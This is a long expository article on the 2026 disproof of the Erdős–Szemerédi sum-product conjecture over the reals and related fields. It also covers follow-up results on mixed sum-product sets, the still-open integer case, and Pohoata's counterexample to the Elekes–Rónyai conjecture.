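In the pigeonhole argument, the terms a₁/x, …, a_k/x are usually not units, because x is a sum of units and such a sum is usually not a unit itself. Requiring every term to be a unit of the field makes solutions harder to find. Q(√5) has the solution 1/φ + 1/φ² = 1 (roughly 0.618 + 0.382), where φ is the golden ratio. But no two units in Q(√3) add to 1. If u = a + b√3 is a unit, its norm is 1, so the norm of 1 − u is 2 − 2a, which is even, and 1 − u cannot be a unit.

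Bloom and colleagues get around the problem by comparing sums with each other. They count the solutions of

x₁+…+x_k = y₁+…+y_k

with all 2k terms in a box A of units. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality there are at least |A|^(2k)/|kA| of them. If Y is a large enough constant and k is large enough compared with Y, this is at least |A|^(3k/2).

Some of these solutions are trivial, such as those where the y's are the x's in another order, of which there are at most k!·|A|^k. Others split into shorter equations. Hölder's inequality shows that at least |A|^(k/4) solutions remain in which no smaller group of terms cancels. Moving all the terms except y_k to the left and dividing by y_k leaves 2k−1 units that add up to 1. The terms that gain a minus sign are still units because −1 is a unit.

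For some fixed number of terms and some constant C > 1, there are number fields of arbitrarily large degree d in which the equation has at least C^d non-degenerate solutions in units (Theorem 1.6, proved as Theorem 6.3).

Mathematicians expect far fewer solutions when the equation has only two terms. Jan-Hendrik Evertse proved that x₁+x₂ = 1 has at most 3·7^(3d) solutions in the units of a field of degree d. In the 1990s, Gerhard Niklasch generalised a conjecture of Stewart, proposing that the number is at most exp(d^(2/3+o(1))). For d = 1,000, Evertse's bound is about e^5,839, while Niklasch's is e^100, ignoring the o(1). Theorem 1.6 does not affect this conjecture, because the pigeonhole principle does not force sums of only two units to coincide.

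## Counterexamples in finite fields, p-adic numbers and function fields

The disproof uses the real numbers only in its last step, where one embedding maps the algebraic integers in A to real numbers. Bloom and colleagues replaced this step to get counterexamples modulo a prime and in the p-adic numbers, and reworked the whole argument for function fields.

### Sums and products modulo a prime

For a prime p, the field F_p consists of the numbers 0 to p−1, added and multiplied modulo p. In F_13, for example, 7+8 = 2 and 5×8 = 1, so dividing by 5 is the same as multiplying by 8. The modulus has to be prime so that we can divide by every nonzero number. Modulo 12, for example, 3×4 = 0, so we can't divide by 3 or 4.

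Bourgain, Katz and Tao proved the first sum-product theorem in F_p in *A sum-product estimate in finite fields, and applications*. They used it to bound how often points and lines can meet in a plane over F_p, and how few distances a set of points can have. Computer scientists use such theorems to build extractors, which turn weakly random inputs into almost uniform random bits. Nets Katz explained in Quanta Magazine's *Smaller Is Better* that a guarantee of growth is a stronger statement in F_p than in the real numbers, because a set in F_p has little room to grow.

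Because of that lack of room, the conjecture needs a limit on the size of A. If A is the whole of F_p, it has only p sums and p products. Bourgain and colleagues tentatively suggested that one of the two sets might always have at least about |A|^(2−ε) or p^(1−ε) elements, whichever is smaller. But Garaev reported in *An explicit sum-product estimate in F_p* that this was already known to be false. In *The sum-product estimate for large subsets of prime fields*, Garaev (2007) describes a construction by Mei-Chu Chang that shows why.

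Choose a number g whose powers run through all the nonzero elements of F_p, and take the first M powers. An interval of M consecutive numbers contains about M²/p of these powers on average, so some interval contains at least about that many. Let A be the set of these powers in that interval. It lies in an arithmetic progression of length M and in a geometric progression of length M, so it has at most 2M sums and at most 2M products. Since |A| is at least about M²/p, both counts are at most about 2√(p|A|).

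For a set of size √p, this is about |A|^1.5. It is smaller than |A|² by a power of |A| whenever |A| is p^δ with δ above 1/3. Garaev therefore proposed a corrected conjecture, with the smaller of |A|^(2−ε) and |A|^(1/2)·p^(1/2−ε) as the lower bound. Garaev proved that Chang's construction is optimal up to a constant factor for sets larger than p^(2/3). Under the corrected conjecture, sets smaller than about p^(1/3) would still have almost |A|² sums or products.

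### What holds for small sets

Bourgain and colleagues proved that if |A| lies between p^δ and p^(1−δ), then A has at least about |A|^(1+ε) sums or products, where ε > 0 depends on δ. Konyagin's *A sum-product estimate in fields of prime order* removed the lower limit on |A| for sets smaller than √p. Garaev found the first explicit exponent, 15/14. After a series of improvements, *Attaining the exponent 5/4 for the sum-product problem in finite fields* (Mohammadi and Stevens, 2021) reached 5/4 for sets of size up to about √p, apart from logarithmic factors.

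Elekes's argument for the exponent 5/4 in the real numbers does not carry over directly to F_p, because it relies on the Szemerédi–Trotter theorem, which fails there. The plane over F_p has p² points and p² non-vertical lines, with p points on each line, so there are p³ incidences. The theorem's bound would be only about p^(8/3).

In September 2026, Lewko (2026, *A Szemerédi–Trotter Theorem in Arbitrary Fields*) and, independently, Miao and Xie (2026, *The Szemerédi-Trotter Estimate in Finite Field with its Applications*) proved that the theorem holds with one extra term, the number of points times the number of lines, divided by p. Elekes's argument works with this version, and Miao and Xie used it to obtain the exponent 5/4, without logarithmic losses, for all sets of size up to p^(2/3), where Garaev's bound takes over. Lewko obtained the exponents 52/41 (about 1.268) for sets of size up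 to p^(41/71) and 49/38 (about 1.289) for sets of size up to p^(1/3), both with an arbitrarily small loss. ChatGPT 6 helped prove a key lemma in Lewko's paper.

### Moving the real sets to the p-adic numbers

The p-adic numbers Q_p fill gaps between the rational numbers, as the real numbers do, but they use a different notion of distance. Two whole numbers are close in Q_p if a high power of p divides their difference. In Q_13, for example, 3 has a square root. The square of 4 differs from 3 by 13, and the square of 108 differs from 3 by 11,661, which is 69×13². Continuing in this way gives whole numbers that approach a square root of 3 in Q_13. The field Q(√3) therefore embeds in Q_13, as it does in the real numbers.

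This works because 13 is a split prime in Q(√3). A field K of degree d in which p splits completely has d embeddings into Q_p, and any of them can replace the real embedding at the end of the proof. The field must still be totally real with a bounded root discriminant, because the proof counts A through its real values. Given such fields for a prime p, the construction produces arbitrarily large sets A in Q_p with at most |A|^(2−c) sums and at most as many products, where the same c works for every p.

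### Reducing modulo p without collisions

When p splits completely in K, each prime ideal that divides p also lets us reduce the algebraic integers of K to elements of F_p. For example, in Q(√3) with p = 13, we can replace √3 by 4, because 4² = 16 = 3 in F_13. Then 2+√3 becomes 6 and 2−√3 becomes −2 = 11. Their product is still 1, because 6×11 = 66 = 5×13+1.

Reduction preserves sums and products, but it can map different elements to the same one. For example, √3 and 4 both become 4. Collisions among the sums or products of A are harmless, since the proof needs there to be few distinct sums and products, but collisions within A itself could make the set too small.

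The norm rules these out if p is large enough. If two different elements of A collide, the prime ideal divides their difference, and so p divides the norm of the difference. This norm is a nonzero whole number, so its size is at least p. (In the example, 4−√3 has norm 13.) On the other hand, all values of the elements of A have size at most 2Xe^Y. The values of a difference have size at most 4Xe^Y, and its norm has size at most (4Xe^Y)^d. As long as

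(4Xe^Y)^d < p,

no two elements of A collide.

Here X and Y are the constants of the real construction, so d can be as large as a constant times log p. Bloom and colleagues also need |A| to be below p^δ, so they choose d to be the largest power of 2 that satisfies both conditions. Doubling d would violate one of them, so A cannot be far too small either.

Theorem 1.7 is the resulting disproof for F_p. In the precise form that they prove as Theorem 7.2, there are constants c > 0 and f between 0 and 1 with the following property. For every δ between 0 and 1 and every prime p that is large enough in terms of δ, there is a set A in F_p with

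p^(fδ) < |A| < p^δ and max(|A+A|, |AA|) ≤ |A|^(2−c).

Chang's construction had already given power savings for sets of size between p^(1/3) and p. The theorem is new for smaller sets, where it refutes Garaev's corrected conjecture. The conjecture fails even when restricted to sets with fewer than p^δ elements, however small δ is.

### Making a chosen prime split

A given prime p may not split in Martinet's towers, so Lemma 7.1 provides fields in which it does. There is a single constant C such that, for every prime p and every power d of 2, p splits completely in some totally real field of degree d with discriminant at most C^d.

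The proof starts from the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23, leaving out p if it is one of them. It uses all totally real fields with a symmetry group of 2-power order in which p splits completely and only the chosen primes ramify. Combining two such fields gives another, so they all fit into a single, possibly infinite, extension of the rational numbers. If the symmetry group S of this extension is infinite, the extension contains suitable fields of degree 2, 4, 8 and so on.

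The chosen primes are odd and the symmetry groups have 2-power order, so each prime q contributes a factor of less than q to each field's root discriminant. The root discriminant is therefore less than 3×5×7×11×13×17×19×23 = 111,546,435, which serves as C.

It remains to show that S is infinite. One can describe a group by generators, elements that produce all the others, and relations, equations between the generators from which all other equations follow. More relations make a group smaller. The Golod–Shafarevich criterion, in a form sharpened by Gaschütz and Vinberg, states that a finite group of 2-power order that needs g generators must have more than g²/4 relations. If S needs g generators and has at most g²/4 relations, it is infinite, which gives infinitely many fields.

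Square roots provide enough generators. Adding the square roots of all the chosen primes to the rational numbers gives a totally real field whose symmetries change the sign of each square root independently. There are at least seven chosen primes, so there are at least seven independent sign changes. The prime 2 may ramify in this field, and p may fail to split. Passing to a smaller field fixes each problem and removes at most one independent sign change. At least five remain, so S needs at least five generators.

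By a standard theorem, S has at most one more relation than generators. With 5 generators it has at most 6 relations, which is less than 5²/4 = 6.25, and the margin is wider with more generators. By comparison, the finite group of five independent sign changes needs 15 relations, five because each change undoes itself and ten because each pair commutes.

The list of primes could not have stopped at 19. If it had, and p were one of the listed primes, the argument would guarantee only 4 generators, but there could be 5 relations, which is more than 4²/4 = 4.

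Bloom and colleagues say that this lemma makes the saving in F_p slightly worse than their saving for real numbers. The difference is large if one uses the lemma's value of C. Replacing 857.57 with 111,546,435 in their estimate for real numbers gives a c of only about 5×10^(−17).

### Function fields and their lower bound

Let q be a power of a prime, and let F_q be the finite field with q elements. The function field F_q(t) consists of fractions of polynomials in t with coefficients in F_q. It lies in the field F_q((t)) of Laurent series, which are power series in t that may include finitely many negative powers. Both fields are infinite, so they contain arbitrarily large finite sets. But they also contain F_q, which does not grow under addition or multiplication, so any lower bound has to allow for exceptions whose size depends on q.

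Bloom and Jones (2012), in *A sum-product theorem in function fields*, proved that every finite set A in such a field satisfies

max(|A+A|, |AA|) ≥ C·|A|^(6/5−ε),

where C > 0 depends on ε and q. They adapted an argument by Solymosi for complex numbers, which draws a disc around each element of A that reaches to its nearest neighbour. In the complex plane, no point lies in more than a fixed number of these discs. In a function field, any two discs are either disjoint or nested, and for A = {1, t, t², …, tⁿ} every disc contains 0. Bloom and Jones showed that a long chain of nested discs forces A to have many sums, so A grows even where Solymosi's argument fails.

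Their proof also gives an exponent of 6/5 in Q_p, but a better exponent of 4/3 follows from the complex case. Konyagin and Rudnev extended Solymosi's exponent of 4/3 to the complex numbers, and any finite set in Q_p lies in a field that also embeds in the complex numbers. Lewko uses the same observation for points and lines.

Bloom and Jones called it natural to conjecture that the true exponent in function fields is 2. Fourteen years later, Bloom and the other three mathematicians disproved that conjecture too.

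### Curves with many points

A simple version of the construction uses only polynomials over F_q, which behave much like whole numbers. Let P consist of polynomials with no roots in F_q, and let G consist of products of linear factors t−a. By unique factorisation, a product of an element of P and an element of G determines both, up to a constant. Products of elements of G often coincide, because they are built from the same few linear factors.

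However, there are only q of these factors, and with a fixed number of them the saving is not a power of |A|. The construction therefore replaces the line, whose points are the possible values of t, with algebraic curves that have more and more points over F_q. These points take the place of the embeddings of a number field. As the number of points grows, so must the genus g, a whole number that measures how complicated a curve is and is 0 for a line. A bounded root discriminant corresponds to the number of points growing at least in proportion to the genus.

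On a curve, the counterparts of polynomials of degree m are sections of degree m, and each nonzero section has m zeros. Dividing all of them by one fixed section turns them into functions on the curve. P now consists of the sections of one degree that vanish at none of the points over F_q, and G consists of the sections of another degree that vanish only at those points. If p₁g₁ = p₂g₂, the ratio p₁/p₂ = g₂/g₁ has no zeros or poles, so it is constant. This argument replaces the golden-ratio lemma. Expanding the functions as power series around one of the points over F_q places A = PG in F_q((t)), just as choosing one embedding placed the earlier sets on the real line.

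By Theorem 7.7, there is a constant c > 0 such that for every prime p, the field F_p((t)) contains arbitrarily large sets A whose sums and products each number at most |A|^(2−c/log p). Theorem 1.8 extends the disproof to F_q((t)) for every power q of p, since this field contains F_p((t)). The proof uses curves found by Jean-Pierre Serre, which have at least a constant times g·log q points, where g is the genus. The saving in the exponent, c/log p, shrinks as p grows because each point saves only a fixed factor but multiplies the size of A by a power of p.

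Better curves exist if q is a perfect square. Yasutaka Ihara, and independently Tsfasman, Vlăduţ and Zink, found sequences of curves with about √q−1 points per unit of genus, which is the largest ratio possible in the limit. Using them, Bloom and colleagues calculated the following exponents from Theorem 7.8:

| q | Points per unit of genus | Exponent for sums | Exponent for products |
|---|---|---|---|
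| 4 | 1 | 1.939 | 1.941 |
| 9 | 2 | 1.964 | 1.972 |
| 1,024 | 31 | 1.906 | 1.906 |
| 1,681 | 40 | 1.910 | 1.912 |

The exponents for q = 9 are worse than those for q = 4, even though the curves have more points. The bound on the products gets worse as the number of elements of order 2 in the curve's class group grows. When q is a power of 2, there are curves that have few such elements and still have the maximal ratio of points to genus.

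The saving of 0.094 for q = 1,024 is about 100,000 times the first saving for real numbers, partly because the counting is much more precise. The Riemann–Roch theorem gives the exact number of sections of degree m, q^(m+1−g), once m is at least 2g−1, whereas the estimates for number fields lost a constant factor in every dimension. The sum of two sections of degree m is also a section of degree m, while adding two real numbers can double their size. Finally, the curves are the best possible, but the known towers of totally real fields have root discriminants well above the proven lower bound.

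G can be much smaller because there are fewer losses to make up for. For q = 1,024, its elements have about 1.3 zeros per point on average. Multiplying by them enlarges the space containing the sums by a factor of about 8,600 per point, compared with e^1,140,402 per embedding in the first calculation for real numbers. Zhang and colleagues raised the real saving to 0.04165, so the function-field saving is now only a little more than twice as large.

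Bloom and colleagues suggest that reducing the function-field sets modulo a prime could give similar exponents in large finite fields of small characteristic, such as those with 2ⁿ elements. Such fields can have large subfields, which are closed under addition and multiplication, so one would first have to check that the reduced sets are far from any subfield.

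## Sets that mix products and sums, and why the integers differ

In *More sum-product type counterexamples* (June 2026), Roche-Newton, Schildkraut and Warren used the sets from the disproof to refute two more beliefs about real numbers. Schildkraut had also worked on the disproof.

Balog conjectured that AA+A, the set of all numbers ab+c with a, b and c in A, always has at least |A|² elements. It can be as small as about |A|², because if A consists of the whole numbers from 1 to n, the numbers ab+c all lie between 2 and n²+n. Roche-Newton, Imre Ruzsa, Chun-Yen Shen and Shkredov later found sets A for which the size of AA+A falls below |A|² by a power of log log|A|, but many experts still expected it to be at least |A|^(2−o(1)). Sophie Stevens and Warren proved the best lower bound, with exponent 3/2+3/170, or about 1.518.

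The other belief was that adding 1 to every element of a set destroys its multiplicative structure. For example, the set {1, 2, 4, 8, 16} has only 9 products, but {2, 3, 5, 9, 17} has 15, the most that five numbers can have. Mathematicians therefore expected that for every large set A of real numbers, AA or (A+1)(A+1) would have nearly |A|² elements. Stevens and Warren had proved this with an exponent of 1+11/38, about 1.289, instead of 2.

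Both beliefs fail because of a single theorem. For some constant c > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets A of real numbers with

|AA+A+A| ≤ |A|^(2−c).

Since (a+1)(b+1) = ab+a+b+1, every element of (A+1)(A+1) is 1 more than an element of AA+A+A. Adding a fixed element of A to everything in AA+A also gives elements of AA+A+A, and similar shifts work for A+A, AA and A(A+1). None of these five sets can be larger than AA+A+A, so the theorem includes the original disproof.

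### Taking out two units

The sets are again of the form A = GP. The values of the units in G have size between e^(−Y) and e^Y under every embedding, and the values of the algebraic integers in P lie within 20 per cent of X. An element of AA+A+A has the form g₁p₁g₂p₂ + g₃p₃ + g₄p₄, with each gᵢ in G and each pᵢ in P. The new step is to take out the factor g₁g₂:

g₁p₁g₂p₂ + g₃p₃ + g₄p₄ = g₁g₂·(p₁p₂ + u·p₃ + v·p₄),

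where u = g₃/(g₁g₂) and v = g₄/(g₁g₂). The inverse of an element of G is also in G, so u and v are products of three elements of G. If G³ is the set of all such products, then

AA+A+A ⊂ GG(PP + G³P + G³P).

The values of u and v have size at most e^(3Y). If X is at least e^(3Y), the values of u·p₃ and v·p₄ have size at most 1.2X², and those of p₁p₂ have size at most 1.44X². The bracket is therefore an algebraic integer whose values all have size below 4X², and there are at most (9X²)^d such integers.

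That is hardly more than the number of pairs in P. If the root discriminant is at most C, then P has at least (X/(5√C))^d elements, so (9X²)^d is at most (225C)^d·|P|². By the covering argument from Althoefer's note, GG is at most 5^d times as large as G. Multiplying the two bounds gives

|AA+A+A| ≤ K^d·|G|·|P|² = K^d·|A|²/|G|, where K = 1125C.

G has at least roughly (Y/C)^d elements, so a large enough constant Y makes |G| at least (2K)^d. The right side is then at most |A|²/2^d. If X and Y stay fixed as d goes to infinity, 2^d is a fixed power of |A|, as in the disproof.

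Bloom and colleagues had bounded |PP| by |P|². The box used here contains all of PP and is not much larger than |P|², but it can also hold anything else of size about X². An element of A has size only about X·e^Y, so even after division by two units it fits into the box once X is large. Adding it raises the bound by only a constant factor per dimension.

Roche-Newton and colleagues used generative AI to develop the ideas and wrote the text themselves. They did not calculate c, but the bounds above give c as about 1.5 × 10^(−10) with the best known towers of totally real fields.

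### Many shifts at once

Adding more elements of A only adds more terms to the bracket. For every fixed k, there are therefore sets for which even AA plus k copies of A has a power saving. Since

(a+m)(b+m) = ab + ma + mb + m²,

a product of two elements of A+m is an element of AA plus 2m elements of A, up to the constant m². The sets A, A+1, A+2, …, A+k can thus all have at most |A|^(2−c) products. The constant c depends on k, because more terms require a larger X.

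In November, *Products of translates* allowed the number of shifts to grow with the size of the set. For every α between 0 and 1, there are arbitrarily large sets A of N real numbers, each with a set D of about N^α shifts, such that the products (a+s)(b+t), with a, b in A and s, t in D, take at most N^(2−c(1−α)) distinct values.

The same factorisation shows why such sets exist. If the shifts s and t are algebraic integers too, then

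(gp+s)(hq+t) = gh·(pq + pt/h + qs/g + st/(gh))

for units g and h in G and elements p and q of P. When the values of s and t have size at most X/e^Y, the bracket again has size at most a constant times X². There are about (X/e^Y)^d such shifts, up to a constant factor per dimension, and A has about X^d elements if X is much larger than Y. Increasing X brings α closer to 1, but the saving stays the same in each dimension while A grows, so the exponent of the saving shrinks in proportion to 1−α.

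The construction gives nothing for N or more shifts. Sian Fang, Danqing He and Xinyu Zhu conjecture that among any N shifts, at least one gives nearly N² products. They prove this for more than about N² shifts. They also show that when the shifts are the elements of A itself, (A+a)(A+a) has at least about N^(5/3) elements for some a in A.

### Two problems the method does not reach

The set A(A+A) contains all numbers a(b+c) with a, b and c in A, and looks much like AA+A. Bloom proved the best lower bound on its size, with exponent 3/2+1/42, or about 1.524. The smallest examples that Roche-Newton and colleagues know of still come from taking A to be the whole numbers from 1 to n. The size of A(A+A) is then smaller than n² by only a power of log n, as in the multiplication table.

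Taking out units does not help here. It gives

g₁p₁(g₂p₂ + g₃p₃) = g₁g₂p₁·(p₂ + (g₃/g₂)·p₃),

and the last term can be e^(2Y) times as large as p₂. In AA+A, the added number was smaller than the product by a factor of about X, so a larger X could absorb any power of e^Y. Now both terms in the bracket grow in proportion to X. The loss of e^(2Y) per dimension remains, and it outweighs the gain from the units, which is only about Y.

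A theorem of Brendan Murphy, Roche-Newton and Shkredov suggests that this is more than a technical difficulty. They proved that A(A+A+A+A) has at least |A|^(2−o(1)) elements for every finite set A of real numbers. A box that contains all sums of four elements is only twice as wide as one for sums of two, so if counting algebraic integers in a box produced a power saving for A(A+A), it would produce one for A(A+A+A+A) too, contradicting the theorem. A counterexample for A(A+A) would have to rely on a difference between sums of two elements and sums of four.

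Roche-Newton and colleagues also tried to make both A+A and the set of all sums a²+b², with a and b in A, small. For A = GP, these sums can be as large as about e^(2Y)·X², and for large Y a box of that size has more than |A|² elements. They did not find a power saving but suspect that one exists.

### Shakan's argument for whole numbers

For whole numbers, the belief about AA+A is true, and the proof takes a few lines. George Shakan gave it in an answer on MathOverflow years before the disproof. Let A be a finite set of positive numbers that are all at least 1 apart, and let M be the largest. Consider the numbers aM+b with a and b in A, which all belong to AA+A. Suppose that two of them are equal:

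aM+b = a′M+b′, with a > a′.

Then (a−a′)M = b′−b. The left side is at least M, because a and a′ are at least 1 apart, but the right side is less than M, because b′ is at most M and b is positive. This contradiction shows that a = a′, and therefore b = b′. The |A|² pairs give |A|² different numbers, so |AA+A| ≥ |A|².

For A = {1, 2, 3}, the largest element is 3 and the numbers 3a+b are

- 4, 5 and 6 for a = 1,
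- 7, 8 and 9 for a = 2,
- 10, 11 and 12 for a = 3.

These are nine different numbers, and AA+A also contains 2 and 3. The argument works like division by M, with a as the quotient and b as the remainder.

If a set of integers A contains 0 or negative numbers, we can keep only the positive or only the negative elements, whichever are more numerous. The same argument works for negative elements after a change of sign, so AA+A always has at least about |A|²/4 elements. The whole numbers from 1 to n show that the exponent 2 cannot be larger.

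Roche-Newton and colleagues call the best possible exponent for a polynomial its expanding exponent. For xy+z, with x, y and z taken from A, the expanding exponent is 2 over the integers and less than 2 over the real numbers. As far as they know, nobody had proved such a difference for any polynomial before. Because their sets consist of algebraic integers, the exponent is also less than 2 over the algebraic integers.

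Shakan's argument does not apply to the sets GP because many of their elements are extremely close together on the real line. Multiplying every element by a large number t would spread them out, but it would also change how products and elements combine in AA+A, because the products would be multiplied by t² and the elements only by t.

However, multiplying every element of A by t does not change the size of A+A or AA. Any counterexample to the sum-product conjecture can therefore be stretched until its elements are at least 1 apart, and it remains a counterexample. So although spacing alone settles the question for AA+A, a proof of the sum-product conjecture for integers has to use a property of integers that well-spaced real numbers lack.

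### Why the counterexamples stay outside the integers

The disproof uses fields whose degree grows in proportion to log|A|. This construction does not work for the integers, because the rational numbers have degree 1 and the only units among the integers are 1 and −1.

The counterexamples modulo a prime do not carry over to the integers either. If we replace each element of F_p with the corresponding whole number from 0 to p−1, the sum set stays small, because every sum is below 2p and so each remainder modulo p corresponds to at most two sums. But the products can be almost as large as p², so many different products can have the same remainder, and the product set may be large even if it is small modulo p.

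In any fixed field, boxes of units and algebraic integers obey the conjecture, as Harrison Lemley and David Chew proved in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions*. Their proof shows what goes wrong when the degree stays fixed and the boxes grow:

1. Suppose that A = GP has at most |A|^(2−δ) products for some fixed δ > 0. In a fixed field, an algebraic integer has few factorisations into two elements of P, so PP has nearly |P|² elements. The saving must come from G.
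2. G must then be large compared with P, which forces Y to be at least a fixed power of |A|.
3. With Y that large, most pairs of elements of A differ enormously in size. If x₁+x₂ = x₃+x₄, where x₁ and x₃ are far larger than the other two, then x₃/x₁ is extremely close to 1.
4. Theorems of Kunrui Yu and E. M. Matveev limit how close such a ratio can be to 1 without being equal to it. They give x₁ = x₃ and therefore x₂ = x₄.

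Almost all pairs therefore have different sums, so A+A has about |A|²/2 elements, which is nearly the maximum. In the disproof, Y stays constant while the degree grows, so step 2 fails. Lemley and Chew's theorem does not cover sets that come from a different field each time, even if all the fields have the same degree.

It also applies only to sets of a particular shape. *Near-quadratic sum-product estimates in fixed number fields* (Zhang, Zeng and Wang, 2026) instead restricts the number of prime factors. Suppose that each element of a set A of N nonzero integers has at most k different prime factors, and that these primes may differ from one element to the next. If k is much smaller than log N/log log N, then A has at least N^(2−o(1)) sums or products. Brandon Hanson, Rudnev, Shkredov and Zhelezov had earlier reached the exponent 5/3 in a result of this type, and Rishika Agrawal, Bloom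 and Giorgis Petridis then raised it to 12/7.

The theorem limits what a counterexample A in the integers could look like. Any subset of A has no more sums or products than A itself, so elements with few prime factors could make up only a tiny part of A. Nearly all its elements would need at least a constant times log N/log log N different prime factors. For N = 10^100 this quotient is about 42, while a typical whole number up to 10^100 has five or six different prime factors. In the sets that Erdős and Szemerédi built in 1983, each element does have about half the quotient, but the number of sums and products falls below |A|^2 only by a factor smaller than any fixed power of N.

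Zhang and colleagues prove the same result in every fixed number field, counting prime ideals instead of primes. They also show that AA+A has nearly N² elements under this condition. The constants in their bounds depend on the field, so neither result contradicts counterexamples in fields of growing degree.

### The conjecture for integers

As of early December 2026, nobody has published a proof or disproof of the sum-product conjecture for integers, and no AI system is known to have settled it. The conjecture is number 52 on the Erdős problems website, which Bloom runs. *The Entropic Sum-Product Phenomenon* (July 2026) describes it as open, and Fang, He and Zhu posed it as a question in November.

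The best general lower bound for the integer exponent is 135/101, which Zhang and colleagues proved for real numbers in September. The only known upper bound is the trivial 2. *Sum-product exponent for the reals* calls it a notorious open problem whether the best possible exponents for integers and real numbers are the same. The exponent for real numbers is now known to be at most 1.95835, so a proof of the conjecture for integers would show that the two exponents differ, while a disproof would leave the question open.

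Bloom and colleagues write only that the conjecture may still be true in number fields of bounded degree, including the original case of the integers. Rudnev was somewhat more positive in comments to New Scientist, as retold by the Brazilian magazine Exame in *IA matemática ajuda a resolver problema que desafiava cientistas há 50 anos* (2026). He thought Erdős's original intuition might still be right for ordinary integers, because the counterexample relies on much more exotic number systems.

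A Russian news report, Rambler's *Математический ИИ помог решить задачу, которая полвека не поддавалась людям*, goes further and paraphrases Bloom as confirming that the conjecture is still true for integers. The paraphrase can only mean that the disproof does not affect that case. Bloom also says in the report that a huge amount of work remains and that mathematicians do not yet fully understand what is going on.

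AI systems have solved several well-known Erdős problems besides the unit distance problem, but they had still solved few of the hardest ones when Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 problems for their interest and difficulty from the 652 that were open in August 2026. Each model had to prove or disprove the conjectures in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent of the problems and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a problem's reputation can be misleading, since even a famously difficult one may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

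## Polynomials in two variables and the Elekes–Rónyai conjecture

The sum-product conjecture is about two polynomials, x+y and xy. One can also ask how few different values a single polynomial f(x,y) can take when x and y run through a finite set A of n real numbers. There are n² pairs, so f takes at most n² values. Elekes conjectured that, apart from two kinds of exception, every polynomial that depends on both variables takes almost n² values. On 1 June 2026, a few days after the sum-product preprint appeared, Cosmin Pohoata of Emory University announced a counterexample. The proof is in Pohoata (2026), *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem*.

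### The two exceptional forms

The polynomial x+y takes only 2n−1 values on the numbers from 1 to n, and xy takes only 2n−1 values on the first n powers of 2. Some other polynomials are these two in disguise:

- x²+y² takes only the values 2, 3, …, 2n on the set {√1, √2, …, √n}.
- xy+x+y equals (x+1)(y+1)−1, so on the set {0, 1, 3, 7, 15, …} of numbers one less than a power of 2, all its values are again one less than a power of 2. There are 2n−1 of them.

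A polynomial is additive if it has the form g(u(x)+v(y)) and multiplicative if it has the form g(u(x)·v(y)), where g, u and v are polynomials in one variable. As Frank de Zeeuw explains in *A survey of Elekes-Rónyai-type problems* (2016), such a polynomial takes few values when x and y are chosen so that u(x) and v(y) run through arithmetic progressions in the additive case and geometric progressions in the multiplicative case.

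Some polynomials take few values only when x and y come from different sets. For example, x+y² takes 2n−1 values if x runs through the numbers from 1 to n and y through their square roots. In *Semialgebraic methods and generalized sum-product phenomena*, Jing, Roy and Tran determined which polynomials can take few values when both variables come from the same set. In the additive case, u must then be a constant multiple of v plus a constant, which rules out x+y².

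In 2000 Elekes and Lajos Rónyai proved that if f is neither additive nor multiplicative, the smallest number of values it can take on n choices of x and n choices of y grows faster than n.

Elekes and Rónyai stated their theorem in terms of surfaces, as Schwartz, Solymosi and De Zeeuw (2013) recall in *Extensions of a result of Elekes and Rónyai*. If the surface z = f(x,y) contains cn² points of an n×n×n grid, where c > 0 is fixed and n is large enough, then f is additive or multiplicative. This covers the case where f takes at most Cn values on n² pairs, because its n most frequent values account for at least n²/C of the pairs, and each of those pairs gives a point where the surface meets an n×n×n grid.

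The theorem applies to distances between points on two lines. If the lines cross at 120°, the squared distance between two points, one on each line, at distances x and y from the crossing is x²+xy+y². This polynomial is neither additive nor multiplicative, so n points on one line and n on the other always determine many more than n distances when n is large. If the lines are perpendicular, the squared distance is x²+y², and some choices of points give only about 2n distances.

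### From 3/2 to 2

The theorem of 2000 shows only that the number of values grows faster than n. Elekes conjectured that this number is at least n^(2−ε) for every ε > 0 and all large enough n, and his conjecture is often called the Elekes–Rónyai problem.

Orit Raz, Micha Sharir and Solymosi proved a lower bound of n^(4/3), up to a constant factor, by counting coincidences f(a,b) = f(a′,b′). For each pair (b,b′), the equation f(x,b) = f(x′,b′) describes a curve in the plane, and a coincidence means that the point (a,a′) lies on that curve. If the n² curves are different enough from one another, they pass through the n² points at most about n^(8/3) times in total, the same bound as for lines. So f must take at least about n⁴/n^(8/3) = n^(4/3) values.

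This argument fails for f = x+y, because the curve for (b,b′) is the line x−x′ = b′−b, and many pairs give the same line. The main difficulty is showing that this much overlap occurs only for additive and multiplicative polynomials. Solymosi and Joshua Zahl later raised the exponent in the lower bound to 3/2, which is still the best known.

Values can repeat much more often on part of the grid. Makhul, Roche-Newton and colleagues (2018), in *Constructions for the Elekes-Szabó and Elekes-Rónyai problems*, found a polynomial of neither exceptional form that takes only n values on about n^(3/2) of the n² pairs, so each value occurs about √n times on average. But these pairs are a vanishing fraction of the grid as n grows, so the example was consistent with Elekes's conjecture.

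### Pohoata's polynomial

Pohoata's counterexample is

f(x,y) = x + y + (x−y)².

The polynomial f is not additive. Because f has degree 2 and contains the term −2xy, g would have to be quadratic and u and v linear. Then f would be a quadratic polynomial in some combination ax+by, so its linear part would be a multiple of ax+by and its quadratic part a multiple of (ax+by)². But these parts are x+y and (x−y)². The polynomial is not multiplicative either, because g, u and v would then all have to be linear, and the result would contain no x² term. ChatGPT supplied the formal version of this check, but Pohoata says the mathematical ideas in the paper are all human.

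Theorem 1.1 of the paper states that for some constant c > 0 there are arbitrarily large finite sets A of real numbers on which f takes at most |A|^(2−c) values.

### Remainders of whole numbers

The construction has a simple version with fractions. Let x and y be whole numbers from 1 to N, and let Q be a product of different odd primes. Then

Q²·f(x/Q, y/Q) = Q(x+y) + (x−y)².

We write f_Q(x,y) for the right side. Multiplying by Q² does not change the number of different values, so f takes as many values on the fractions 1/Q, 2/Q, …, N/Q as f_Q does on the whole numbers from 1 to N.

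f_Q is useful because its first term is divisible by Q, so only the square (x−y)² is left modulo any prime factor of Q. For Q = 3×5 = 15, every value of f_Q is therefore a square modulo both 3 and 5. The squares are 0 and 1 modulo 3, and 0, 1 and 4 modulo 5. A number's remainders modulo 3 and 5 together determine its remainder modulo 15, so the values of f_Q use at most 2×3 = 6 of the 15 remainders, namely 0, 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10.

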